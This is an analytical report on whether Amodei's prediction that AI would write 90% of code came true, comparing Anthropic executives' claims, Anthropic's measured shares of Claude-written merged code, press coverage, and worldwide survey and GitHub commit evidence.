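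In mid-January Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Its uses include reorganising a downloads folder and turning pictures of receipts into a spreadsheet (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*, Cherny said Claude Code had generated "pretty much" all of Cowork's code, and the product manager, Felix Rieseberg, said the app had taken about a week and a half. The Decoder adds that the team had already built prototypes and that Cowork builds on the existing Claude Code. This makes the speed less impressive but doesn't reduce Claude's share of the new code.

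Some of the press had already declared the prediction fulfilled. On 14 January, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported that the prediction had "hardened into an operational reality". Its main evidence was Amodei's "absolutely true" from October, but it omitted the "not uniformly" that followed. It also cited two narrower figures, Cherny's for his own work and an internal estimate that AI had generated roughly 90% of the codebase of one product, Claude Code.

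Later that month, Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he had engineers who say "I don't write any code anymore" and who instead edit what the model writes (Fortune, 2026).

Cherny made his broadest claim in late January, in reply to Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who had written Nano Chat with only autocomplete the previous autumn. *Claude Code #4*, a roundup of news about the tool, quotes Karpathy as saying that he did about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete in November, but 80% through agents by December. He still advised watching the models "like a hawk" on any code that mattered.

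Cherny answered that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months and that he didn't "even make small edits by hand". He had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. He put the share for the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%".

Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported Cherny's claims in Fortune on 29 January, along with the spokesperson's figures of 70 to 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code. The Claude Code figure casts some doubt on Cherny's claims, because it would be odd for the company as a whole to rely on Claude more than the team that makes the tool. But the figure may describe the existing codebase, as it does in Tech Newsday's version. It would then include lines people typed in the product's early days, and Claude's share of new code could be higher.

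The spokesperson's range of 70 to 90% deserves more weight than Cherny's company-wide figure, because Cherny knew his own work best and mentioned the company-wide figure only in passing in a social media post. But the range spread less widely. On 2 February, the day before Krieger spoke, eWeek's *'I Don't Write Code Anymore'* (2026) cited Fortune's reporting and described the change across Anthropic as "nearly universal", but left out the range.

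### What Krieger said on stage

Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, was Anthropic's chief product officer before he moved to Labs. Jeetu Patel, president of the networking company Cisco, interviewed him at the company's AI summit. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* quotes him saying "Claude is now writing Claude", and that for most products at Anthropic "it's effectively 100% just Claude writing".

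Taken literally, the first remark is wrong, because a language model is a very large set of numbers that are adjusted by training, not written as code. Claude can write the software that runs the training and the apps through which people use the model. The Mainstream's *Anthropic moves close to full AI written code* quotes another sweeping line from the same conversation, that "Claude products and Claude code are being entirely written by Claude". "Claude code" and "Claude Code" sound the same, so Krieger may have meant the product Claude Code, for which the spokesperson had just given a figure of about 90%.

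The statement about "most products" is more careful. It leaves out the remaining products and code that belongs to no product, such as research experiments and the systems that train new models. "Effectively" allows for some human edits. Krieger was also talking only about who writes the code. Later in February, Cherny explained that Anthropic was still hiring developers because someone has to "prompt the Claudes", talk to customers and decide what to build next (quoted in Willison, 2026).

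Krieger also said Claude was producing pull requests of "2 to 3,000" lines, especially, according to The Mainstream, in his own Labs team. Cherny's pull requests in December had averaged about 150 added lines. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about seven hours to read 2,500 lines, so a team that merges several such changes a day can't check them all closely by eye.

Krieger said Anthropic had addressed this problem by building "all the right scaffolds" around Claude "to let us trust it". The safeguard he described in most detail was using Claude to review code as well. Anthropic had trained and prompted it to be adversarial, meaning that it looks for reasons to reject the code. Krieger called it a "super tough grader" that would list the security vulnerabilities in his pull requests and suggest how to restructure the code. Cherny had similarly written on X that Claude reviewed every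 pull request at Anthropic and "catches and fixes many issues".

An AI reviewer can read 2,500 lines in minutes and catch slips that the same model made while working on something else. But if Claude writes a flaw because it misunderstands how an attack works, it may well misunderstand the attack when reviewing the code too. People therefore still took part in reviews. The Mainstream reports that Krieger said humans were still responsible for oversight and verification. In June, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that, according to Cherny, a team of Claude reviewers with different personas checked a change before a human approved it. By July, according to notes on Willison's blog, people were still manually reviewing critical changes to Claude Code, while the team relied increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

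Krieger did not explain how the code was counted, or over what period. An earlier interview gives reason to be careful with round numbers attributed to him. In June 2025, when he was still chief product officer, Lenny's Newsletter summarised a conversation with him under the takeaway that AI now wrote 90% of Claude's code. In the transcript, *Mike Krieger*, it is Rachitsky who says "90% of your code roughly". Krieger himself said that Claude Code had generated over half of the company's pull requests, and that the share was "probably over 70%" by then. His figure is lower, and it is a share of pull requests rather than of code. If Claude mostly handled small changes, its share of the lines could have been well below 70%.

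### How Krieger remembered the prediction

Krieger brought up Amodei's forecast himself. In his retelling, Amodei had said that 90% of code would be written "by Claude" and "by the end of the year". Krieger told Jeetu Patel that "people thought it was crazy" at the time, but that Anthropic was "already seeing that trajectory".

Amodei had said three to six months, a period that ended on 10 September 2025. "By the end of the year" adds almost four months. Anthropic had clearly missed the forecast in September, but judged by the later date it missed more narrowly, if at all. Even then, the forecast probably failed for merged code across the company, since the spokesperson's range a month into 2026 only just reached 90% at its upper end.

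Amodei had also said "AI", without naming a model. Krieger's version replaced this with "Claude", a seemingly small change that affects whose code the forecast seems to cover. Programmers everywhere were also using tools from OpenAI, Google and others, so nobody would have predicted that Claude alone would write 90% of the world's code within months. A forecast about Claude makes sense mainly as a forecast about Anthropic's own code. A listener who knew only Krieger's version would therefore assume this narrower forecast, which is much easier to meet than the one Amodei's audience heard in March.

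Krieger's "trajectory" is harder to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put Claude's share of the company's merged code in the "low single digits" before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Amodei spoke two weeks after that release, so whatever trend Anthropic was seeing can't have depended much on a high share of merged code. Staff may have extrapolated from how quickly the models were improving, or from Claude Code's first users inside the company. Either way, people who thought the forecast was crazy had a reason, since the share had to rise from a few percent to 90% in half a year.

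Krieger spoke in the present tense, nearly five months after the 90% deadline, so his figure doesn't show what share of the code Claude was writing in September. That share could have changed a great deal in between, as it did for Karpathy in a few weeks. Krieger's claim is compatible with Greenblatt's estimate that AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code in October.

Krieger's statement is more relevant to Amodei's prediction that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, a date still five weeks away. If Krieger was right, AI was already writing close to all of the code for most of Anthropic's products. But it was not doing so across the whole company if the spokesperson was right, and Anthropic's later figure of more than 80% of merged code in May 2026 also suggests it was not. Krieger's statement provides no evidence about programmers outside Anthropic.

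### How outlets reported it

The news came just after Anthropic had released plug-ins that let Cowork handle legal, sales and other office tasks. Investors were selling shares in companies whose software or services Cowork might replace. *Claude Code #4* reproduces a post, attributed to Bloomberg's reporting, that put the losses at $285 billion. Singh (2026), in *'Claude Writing Claude'*, an article for the Indian site TechStory, linked Krieger's remarks directly to the fall in Indian technology shares.

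ITPro's headline said that Claude's progress "validates a bold prediction" by Amodei. The article was more careful. It kept Krieger's qualifier "most products", gave his current title and quoted Amodei's original words, including the three-to-six-month timeframe. It also warned that developers may trust AI-generated code merely because it looks correct. But it didn't mention that the deadline had passed five months earlier. Its writer, Ross Kelly, certainly knew this, having reported in the autumn that the prediction "hasn't quite come to fruition". A reader could easily have taken the headline to mean that the prediction had come true on schedule.

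The Mainstream, an Indian business technology site, said that Anthropic had gone "well beyond its earlier target of 90%". But Amodei had made a forecast about AI in general, which a company can't beat by changing how its own staff work. The article presented the prediction as one about Anthropic, saying Amodei had suggested AI could handle "about 90% of the company's coding work". It then said this figure "has now nearly been reached in practice", contradicting its earlier statement that Anthropic was far past it. It also left out the qualifier "most products" and said Claude was now writing nearly 100% of the company's internal code.

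Singh made different changes in the TechStory article. Singh reports that Claude writes "nearly all of Anthropic's code" and that Amodei had said AI would "eventually" write 90% of all code. This keeps the prediction's wide scope but removes its deadline. Singh then attributes to Krieger the claim that the company has crossed the 90% threshold internally, and concludes that Anthropic "has turned a long-term prediction into a present reality". The prediction was for three to six months, which is not long-term, and crossing 90% inside one company would not fulfil a prediction about all code.

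Dropping "most products" matters more than dropping "effectively". A few human edits among thousands of lines hardly change the total, but the products that "most" excludes, together with the research code, could be a large part of what Anthropic writes. Without "most products", Krieger's statement also directly contradicts the spokesperson's figure of 70 to 90%, which neither The Mainstream nor Singh mentioned.

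Both of them also called Krieger the chief product officer. The mistake is understandable because Cisco made it too. The heading of Cisco's *Enterprise & AI*, the web page for the session, lists him as "Lead of Anthropic Labs", but the biography underneath, which also misnames him Kevin at one point, says he is chief product officer. Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap* uses the old title as well. The old title slightly inflates the claim, because a chief product officer would be speaking about products they were in charge of. Krieger had held that job until recently, though, so he was probably still well informed about them.

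Cisco gave the 100% figure little attention. In its long account of the summit, the paragraph on Krieger covers software becoming "a living, breathing system" and helping large companies clean up old code, but doesn't include the figure. The newsroom recap lists a shift toward "100% AI-written code" among the day's highlights, as an industry trend. Neither account mentions Amodei's prediction. The idea that Krieger's statement had settled the prediction came from his own retelling and from the press.

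The same reports made Amodei's newest forecast sound more certain than it was. According to Nolan, Amodei had said in Davos that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The Mainstream quoted him as saying that software engineering "will be completely obsolete" in that time. As in March 2025, a statement about what AI might be able to do was reported as a certainty about people's jobs.

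### Amodei's verdict on his own prediction

Amodei gave his own assessment ten days after Krieger spoke, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When Amodei said that AI was "almost there" for software engineering, Patel asked by what measure. He pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run, already write all the lines of software in one sense, so the share of lines written is a poor measure of productivity.

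Amodei agreed, and said that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about code. He recalled saying that AI would write "90% of the lines of code in three to six months", and said, "That happened, at least at some places." He said it had happened at Anthropic and with many people using its models. He called it "a very weak criterion", far removed from needing 90% fewer engineers.

Amodei, unlike Krieger, correctly remembered the timeframe of three to six months, but he got the date of the prediction wrong. He said he had made it "about eight or nine months ago", when it was eleven. On his dating, the six-month window would have ended between mid-November and mid-December 2025, close to Krieger's "end of the year". A delay between recording and publication can't explain the error, because Amodei discussed Anthropic's January revenue in the same conversation. He may simply have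 a poor memory for dates, but both men's versions gave the prediction more time to come true.

Amodei did not name a unit in March 2025, so the word "lines" is new evidence for the ordinary reading of his remark.

"At least at some places" is a much lower standard than the original forecast. By that standard, a single start-up where AI wrote nearly all the code would have made the prediction true, and Armin Ronacher's one infrastructure component might almost have done so in September. Listeners would not have taken Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code to mean only that this would happen somewhere. The phrase does make clear that it hadn't happened everywhere, which Amodei had not said so plainly in October.

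His specific claim about Anthropic is also doubtful. He left out the "not uniformly" he had conceded to Benioff, although his company's spokesperson had just given a range that started at 70%. He did not say when Anthropic had reached 90%, so his claim doesn't show whether the prediction came true by its deadline.

Amodei did not claim that his twelve-month prediction had come true, even though Krieger had just given a figure that would have helped support that claim. He treated 90% and 100% of the code as separate stages, with a big difference in productivity between them, and did not say that Anthropic had reached the second. He told Dwarkesh Patel to expect AI that can do coding from end to end in "one or two years", longer than the six to twelve months he had suggested in Davos a few weeks earlier.

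## How can 100%, 90% and 80% all describe Anthropic's code?

The three figures count different code. Mike Krieger's "effectively 100%" covered most of Anthropic's products. The company leaders' figure of 90% or more included scripts and experiments. The 80% figure, the only one Anthropic measured, is the share of merged lines it could trace to Claude in May 2026.

### The June 2026 measurement

The 80% figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, a post that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026 for the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group. They wrote that as of May, Claude had authored more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. This was the first company-wide figure to come with much of a definition, which Greenblatt had asked for in October. The definition is in the post's third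 footnote.

In January, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* had given a vaguer figure of 70–90%, the same range that a spokesperson gave Fortune that month. But this was the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include a function that an engineer typed after Claude had explained the problem. Anthropic gave the range "across teams", which might mean that it runs from the lowest team to the highest, or that Anthropic was unsure of a single company-wide figure. The article introduced a tool that lets customers measure how much code they commit with Claude's help, so Anthropic could presumably have been more exact about its own code.

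In the June footnote, Favaro and Clark acknowledge that Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, and explain that this estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Their own figure covers only lines "merged to production" and counts only those that "can be attributed to Claude", which is narrower than the main text's claim about what Claude "authored".

The 80% figure leaves out scripts and experiments, which could explain the whole difference between it and the 90% figure. If Claude wrote 80% of the merged lines and all of the scripts and experiments, and there were equal numbers of lines in each group, Claude would have written 90% of the total. This is easy to believe of a company that runs experiments all day, but Anthropic has not published how much of this unmerged code its staff produce.

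Anthropic gives two further reasons why 80% may be too low, even for merged code. One is that its "attribution pipeline", the system that works out which lines came from Claude, "has gaps". Anthropic does not explain the gaps, but copying and pasting is an obvious candidate. If an engineer asks Claude for a function in a chat window and pastes the answer into a file, the record may look much the same as if the engineer had typed it. Anthropic's staff used chatbots this way before coding agents arrived, so the "low single digits" figure for early 2025 may also be too low.

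The other reason is that the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code. Programmers have long used ordinary programs to write some of their code. For example, a tool can read a description of a database and produce thousands of lines for storing and retrieving the data. Neither a person nor an AI model wrote these lines, but they lower Claude's percentage because Anthropic divides Claude's lines by all merged lines.

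An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose Anthropic merges 100 lines and attributes 80 of them to Claude. Of the other 20, ordinary programs generated 8, Claude wrote 5 that the pipeline missed, and people typed 7. Claude therefore wrote 85 lines in total. Excluding the 8 auto-generated lines, Claude wrote 85 of the remaining 92, or about 92%.

### How large are the gaps?

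Anthropic hasn't published the size of either gap, so outsiders can't make this correction with real numbers. If the uncorrected share is exactly 80%, roughly half of the remaining lines would have to be auto-generated or written by Claude for the corrected share to reach 90%.

That is quite likely, given how much code Anthropic was merging. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, or 800 lines for every 100 before. If 80% were attributed to Claude, that is 640 lines, leaving 160. If people had typed all 160, they would have been typing much more by hand than in 2024, when they typed most of their code. That is hard to believe when one employee reported writing no code for about five months. If they typed 70 and the other 90 were auto-generated, Claude's corrected share would be 640 out of 710, or 90%.

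The calculation is rough because it applies a company-wide percentage to a typical engineer, but it suggests that by May 2026 Claude accounted for about 90% of the merged code that people or models wrote.

The method may also overcount Claude's share, which Favaro and Clark do not discuss. If Claude moves or reformats a file, a poorly designed pipeline could credit it with lines that a person wrote. The pipeline could also credit Claude with a whole pull request that an engineer partly typed. Anthropic has not said how it treats these cases, or lines that Claude drafted and a person then rewrote. "Conservative" therefore fairly describes the two gaps in the footnote, but not necessarily the whole method.

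News sites picked different numbers from the same post, so their headlines seemed to contradict each other. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the leaders' estimate in its headline, though its text gave both figures and explained that the higher one includes scripts and experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the measured figure and did not mention the estimate.

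### What this implies for "most products"

Krieger's claim of 100% for most products is compatible with a company-wide figure of just over 80%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that those products make up 70% of Anthropic's merged lines and that Claude writes all of those lines. If Claude also writes 40% of the other 30%, which would include the research code, that adds 12 points and brings the company-wide share to 82%.

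In this example, Claude writes well under half of the code outside those products. Krieger's statement would be true, but a listener who applied it to the whole company would be badly wrong about the research code. That code could be the most relevant to judging how close AI is to building its own successor.

Krieger also spoke three months before the measurement date, when the company-wide share was probably lower. If it was 74% in February and the wholly AI-written products still made up 70% of merged lines, Claude would have been writing only about 13% of everything else. That seems too low for a company whose researchers were using coding agents every day, so either those products made up less of the code or Krieger's 100% was too high.

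Anthropic's method of measurement could also explain part of the difference. If 8 lines in 100 were auto-generated and the pipeline missed 5 of Claude's, as in the earlier example, a team whose members typed no code would still score only 87%. Krieger was describing who writes the code, and a description of that kind would not count a database tool's output against Claude. So the products he called 100% might have scored in the eighties on the June measure. Anthropic has not published the share for each product or team, so we can't tell this explanation from the one about research code.

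Boris Cherny's "pretty much 100%" is harder to reconcile with the measurement because he applied it to the rest of Anthropic without excluding research. For merged code, his figure could be right only if people typed almost none of the lines that Anthropic did not attribute to Claude.

### When did Claude pass 90%?

A newer official figure came from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it a week later. The day after the first filing, LeMagIT published *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), whose headline said that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code. On 5 November the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported more specifically, in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), that the amended filing put Claude's share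 of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 at over 90%.

The Chinese report carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so its exact wording may be inaccurate, but the French headline supports the number. The meaning of "contributions" is less certain. If these are merged lines, counted as they were in June, the share rose from over 80% to over 90% in four months. If they are pull requests, the two figures aren't comparable, because a pull request can contain one line or three thousand.

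金融界 also reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who typed as much as in 2024 would have typed only about 2% of the total. If as much as 10% of the code was not attributed to Claude, most of that 10% must have been auto-generated code or code by Claude that the pipeline missed.

These figures allow only loose dates for when Claude's share passed 90%:

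| Measure | Best available figures | When it passed 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged lines attributed to Claude | Over 80% in May 2026; over 90% in September 2026, if the filing counts lines | Probably between May and September 2026 |
| Merged lines, corrected for both gaps | None published | Unknown; possibly by May 2026 |
| All code, including scripts and experiments | Leaders' estimates of 90% or more | Unknown; before June 2026, if the leaders were right |
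| Code for most products | "Effectively 100%" in February 2026 | By February 2026, if Krieger was right |

The date for attributed lines assumes that "more than 80%" in May did not mean more than 90%. That is a safe assumption, because Anthropic would hardly have understated its figure by ten points in a post about how fast AI is advancing. On this measure, Anthropic passed 90% between eight and twelve months after Amodei's deadline of 10 September 2025, and therefore also after the twelve-month date of 10 March 2026.

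Nobody can tell from public data when the corrected share reached 90%. The only official figures for merged lines before the filing are low single digits in early 2025 and 80% in May 2026. A straight line between them gives a little under 40% on 10 September 2025 and about 45% in late October, when Greenblatt estimated 50%. Adoption surely rose less evenly than that, and Claude's share may have jumped when better models came out in the winter. But the corrected share could have been 90% by the deadline only if the attributed share was far above the line, or the gaps were far larger than they plausibly were in 2026. Greenblatt had expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026. The corrected share may well have reached it in that period, while the attributed share probably took slightly longer.

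We may never know when Claude's share of code, including scripts, reached 90%. Amodei gave no date when he said in February 2026 that 90% had "happened" at Anthropic. Engineers delete many of their scripts, so even Anthropic may not have the records to reconstruct this share for September 2025. It could probably reconstruct the share for merged code. Anthropic has already charted merged code per person for every quarter since early 2021, and a similar chart of Claude's share would settle much of the argument about the deadline.

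Anthropic has also begun to publish figures for how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In September, Campbell (2026) reported that the company put this share at 26%, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure measures a share of work, so it does not conflict with a 90% share of the code. A researcher can choose an experiment, have Claude write all the code for it and still lead the work.

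### Has anyone outside Anthropic checked?

No outsider appears to have audited the share of code written by AI. Anthropic gives a figure in its *S-1/A-1*, but the cover carries the standard warning that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Still, investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has a much stronger reason to be careful there than at a conference.

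The closest outside scrutiny has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but it concerned how much AI speeds up research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, a company assessment of the dangers of its own models, and did not think the report adequately supported it. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. This is a reason to give the measured 80% more weight than the leaders' 90%, since the leaders were also estimating from impressions.

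METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is also about the speed of research. To check the share of code written by Claude, an outsider would need a sample of merged lines and Anthropic's rules for attributing them to Claude.

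## How much code outside Anthropic was written by AI?

AI was probably writing 20 to 40% of the world's new code when the 90% deadline passed in September 2025, and about half by mid-2026. These are rough estimates, because much of the world's code is in private repositories and nobody has a representative sample. The evidence comes from company statements, surveys of programmers and counts of public code. This evidence has many flaws, but very little of it suggests a worldwide share near 90% on either of Amodei's dates.

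### What other companies reported

In October 2024, Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, according to *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) gives later figures from the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, of 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. So around the time of the deadline, AI was writing half the new code at a company that builds some of the world's best models.

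The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates this code and human developers then review it. That description leaves unclear whether accepted autocomplete suggestions count, and how Google counts a line that an engineer later edits. The 2024 figure must have consisted mostly of autocomplete and similar suggestions, because coding agents only became common in the first half of 2025. By April 2026 Pichai was calling the work "truly agentic", with engineers supervising AI systems that work on their own. The kind of help Google counted therefore changed a good deal between the first figure and the last.

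Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce has given a similar figure. Nolan reports both figures without defining what they count, so they could include autocomplete and code that people later edited. For OpenAI, Nolan quotes only a researcher who posts as Roon, who said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of Roon's own code. Meta's target, according to Semafor, was to reach roughly Google's level by mid-2026, which doesn't show how much of its code AI actually wrote.

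All these companies sell AI products or use AI to attract investors, and their programmers tend to get new tools early, so their figures are probably higher than the average employer's. If AI wrote only half of Google's new code in autumn 2025, it is very unlikely to have written 90% of all new code.

The most quoted estimate for ordinary businesses comes from Fortune. In January, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that AI had been writing about 20 to 40% of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic, but he gave no source. Two days later, Nolan, also in Fortune, cited figures of about 30% from Microsoft, Salesforce and a study in the journal *Science*, which is the middle of Kahn's range. If Kahn relied on the same figures, his estimate was out of date when it appeared, because Microsoft's Satya Nadella had given his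 figure nine months earlier and the study's data ended in December 2024. But a survey from the same winter supports the lower half of Kahn's range.

### What programmers reported

That survey came from DX (2025), a company that sells software for measuring the productivity of engineering teams. In the fourth quarter of 2025, developers at 266 companies estimated that AI had written 22% of their merged code. DX counted AI-generated code that people merged without major rewrites, whether it came from agents or autocomplete.

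Developers who used AI daily said it wrote 24% of their code, while those who used it only monthly said just over 20%. The second figure is oddly high for people who open an AI tool once a month. Some respondents were probably guessing, or giving a number they had heard for their whole team.

In the first quarter of 2026, which includes Amodei's twelve-month date, the average rose to 27.4% across more than 500 companies. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) says the rise was smaller than DX had expected after the much better models of late 2025, and suggests that most teams had not yet changed how they worked.

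The average then jumped to 51.9% in the second quarter, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). Part of this jump may come from a change in method, since DX's earlier reports specified merged code and its June definition did not mention merging. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), published in July, also gives different figures for the earlier quarters, 24% and 34%, without explaining the change. The second-quarter rise was therefore about 18 or 25 points, depending on which first-quarter figure is used.

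DX warns that in self-reports, developers may undercount what an agent did while they were busy elsewhere, or exaggerate if they think their employer judges them by how much AI they use. DX treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work developers delegate to AI, not as a literal measure of output.

A larger survey from the same months produced a figure close to DX's. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers worldwide about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. It weighted the results to reduce the influence of its own customers. It asked about three kinds of code separately. On average, respondents said that agents had fully written 47% of their code, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with no AI.

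Those averages add up to 112%. Respondents chose ranges such as 21 to 40%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range. Scaled to total 100%, the shares are about 42% for agents, 34% for assisted code and 24% for code without AI. Even if every line written with some AI help counted as AI-written, which is far too generous, the average would be only about 76%.

Of the respondents, 22% said agents wrote more than 80% of their code. Among people who mainly used Claude Code, the figure was 32%. In January, Boris Cherny had predicted on X, in remarks that Nolan quotes, that most of the industry would reach figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", though some would take longer. By summer most of the industry was well short of that. The share of developers who said agents wrote more than 80% of their code was about twice as high in China, Japan and South Korea as in Europe. People who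 worked mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand.

Both surveys average programmers' answers, while Amodei's wording fits a count of lines, and the two methods could give very different results. If one programmer types 1,000 lines and another merges 9,000 lines from an agent, their answers of 0% and 100% average to 50%, but AI wrote 90% of their code.

JetBrains sorted developers into three groups, which makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. About 31% were "agentic coders", who had agents write 84% of their code on average. Another 47% were "AI-assisted coders", who had agents write 40%, and 23% were "manual coders", who had agents write about 10%. If every developer produces the same amount of code, agents write 47% of the total. If each agentic coder produces five times as many lines as anyone else, agents write about 67%, and at ten times as many, about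 74%. The overall share could exceed 84% only if the heaviest agent users among the agentic coders also wrote far more code than the rest of that group.

Other surveys asked looser questions. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes one by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools. Its 979 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The survey left out people who hadn't used AI at work in the past year. In another survey, for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 American technology managers said that AI generated or significantly refactored 51% to 75% of their organisation's weekly code. The managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for software, and they may know less than programmers about how much of the code AI wrote.

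### Evidence from public code

Researchers can examine the code itself in public repositories. For the study in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job. For human examples, they mainly used functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a function from the description.

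They ran the classifier on about 5 million functions from roughly 160,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23 to 24% in France and Germany, 20% in India, and smaller shares in Russia and China. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers.

In tests, the classifier was good at distinguishing human-written functions from AI-written ones. But it was trained on functions that were wholly one or the other, and much real code is a mixture. If a programmer rewrites half of an AI's function, the classifier must still label the whole function as human or AI. Daniotti et al. found that it was somewhat less accurate on code from real conversations with AI models. Its 29% for 2024 is also seven points higher than the 22% that DX's respondents reported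 a year later. Public Python projects may contain more AI-written code than company projects do, or DX's definition may exclude code that the classifier counts.

The study's data end two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so they provide a baseline for the prediction but don't directly show whether it came true.

Counts of signed commits are available for later dates. A commit is a saved set of changes to a codebase, and many coding agents add a line to each commit naming themselves as co-author. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) quotes figures by Paul Kinlan for two weeks that happen to fall close to Amodei's dates. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code signed about 180,000 of the 27.7 million public commits on GitHub, or 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it signed 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%, and all AI coding tools together accounted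 for roughly 5%.

These percentages far understate the true AI-written share. Autocomplete and code pasted from a chatbot leave no signature, and users can switch an agent's signature off. The count also depends on the search method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched data on 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account as author, as some studies do, found 28,154 of them, one thirtieth as many. Kinlan's 0.7% should not be multiplied by 30, though, because that count presumably included signatures in commit messages. Its total for one week is already six times what the account search found in all.

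Another approach is to count projects that contain any trace of an agent, such as a file of instructions for Claude. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, put the share at 22 to 29% in February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) put it at 26 to 33% by April for the same sample, and at 72 to 76% for projects created since the end of August 2025.

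A project with a single agent-written commit counts as much in these totals as one that agents wrote entirely, so the totals measure how widely projects used agents rather than how much code agents wrote. Even among the newer projects with agent files, only about 41% had detectable AI help in more than a fifth of their commits. The sample also overrepresents projects that used agents, because it includes only projects that quickly reached 100 commits and 5,000 lines. Many of the newer projects were tools for AI agents, and one individual had created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft had.

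But Robbes and colleagues also found signs of a lot of hidden AI code. The median commit with no AI signature added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. They thought it implausible that people had begun typing so much more, and concluded that agents had probably written many of the unsigned commits.

GitHub's growth also hints at how much AI code goes unsigned. Weekly public commits roughly doubled between Kinlan's two dates, and signed AI commits account for less than a tenth of the increase. If people made as many commits in March as in September and AI made the rest, AI's share of March commits would have been about 52%. The true figure could be lower, since new users and ordinary automated programs also add commits, or higher, if people had started using AI for commits they used to write themselves.

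Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) cites GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, who wrote in April that the site had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. If people were still writing as much as before, their share would have fallen to about 7%, and AI would already have passed 90%. But the comparison looks unsound. In September 2025, public commits alone were running at 27.7 million a week, or 1.4 billion a year, which exceeds Daigle's 2025 total for public and private commits combined. GitHub's annual report counted 986 million "pushes" for 2025, and one push can contain many commits, so Daigle may have compared pushes in 2025 with commits in 2026.

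### The worldwide share on each date

The ranges in the last two rows of this table are judgements based on all the evidence above.

| | September 2025 | March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey by DX | 22% or 24% (October to December) | 27% or 34% (January to March) | 52% (April to June) |
| Survey by JetBrains | No data | No data | 47%, or 42% after scaling (May to July) |
| Google's new code | 50% (autumn) | No data | 75% (April) |
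| Public commits signed by Claude Code | 0.7% | 4.5% | No data |
| Likely worldwide share | 20–40% | 25–50% | 40–75% |
| Distance from 90% | 50–70 points | 40–65 points | 15–50 points |

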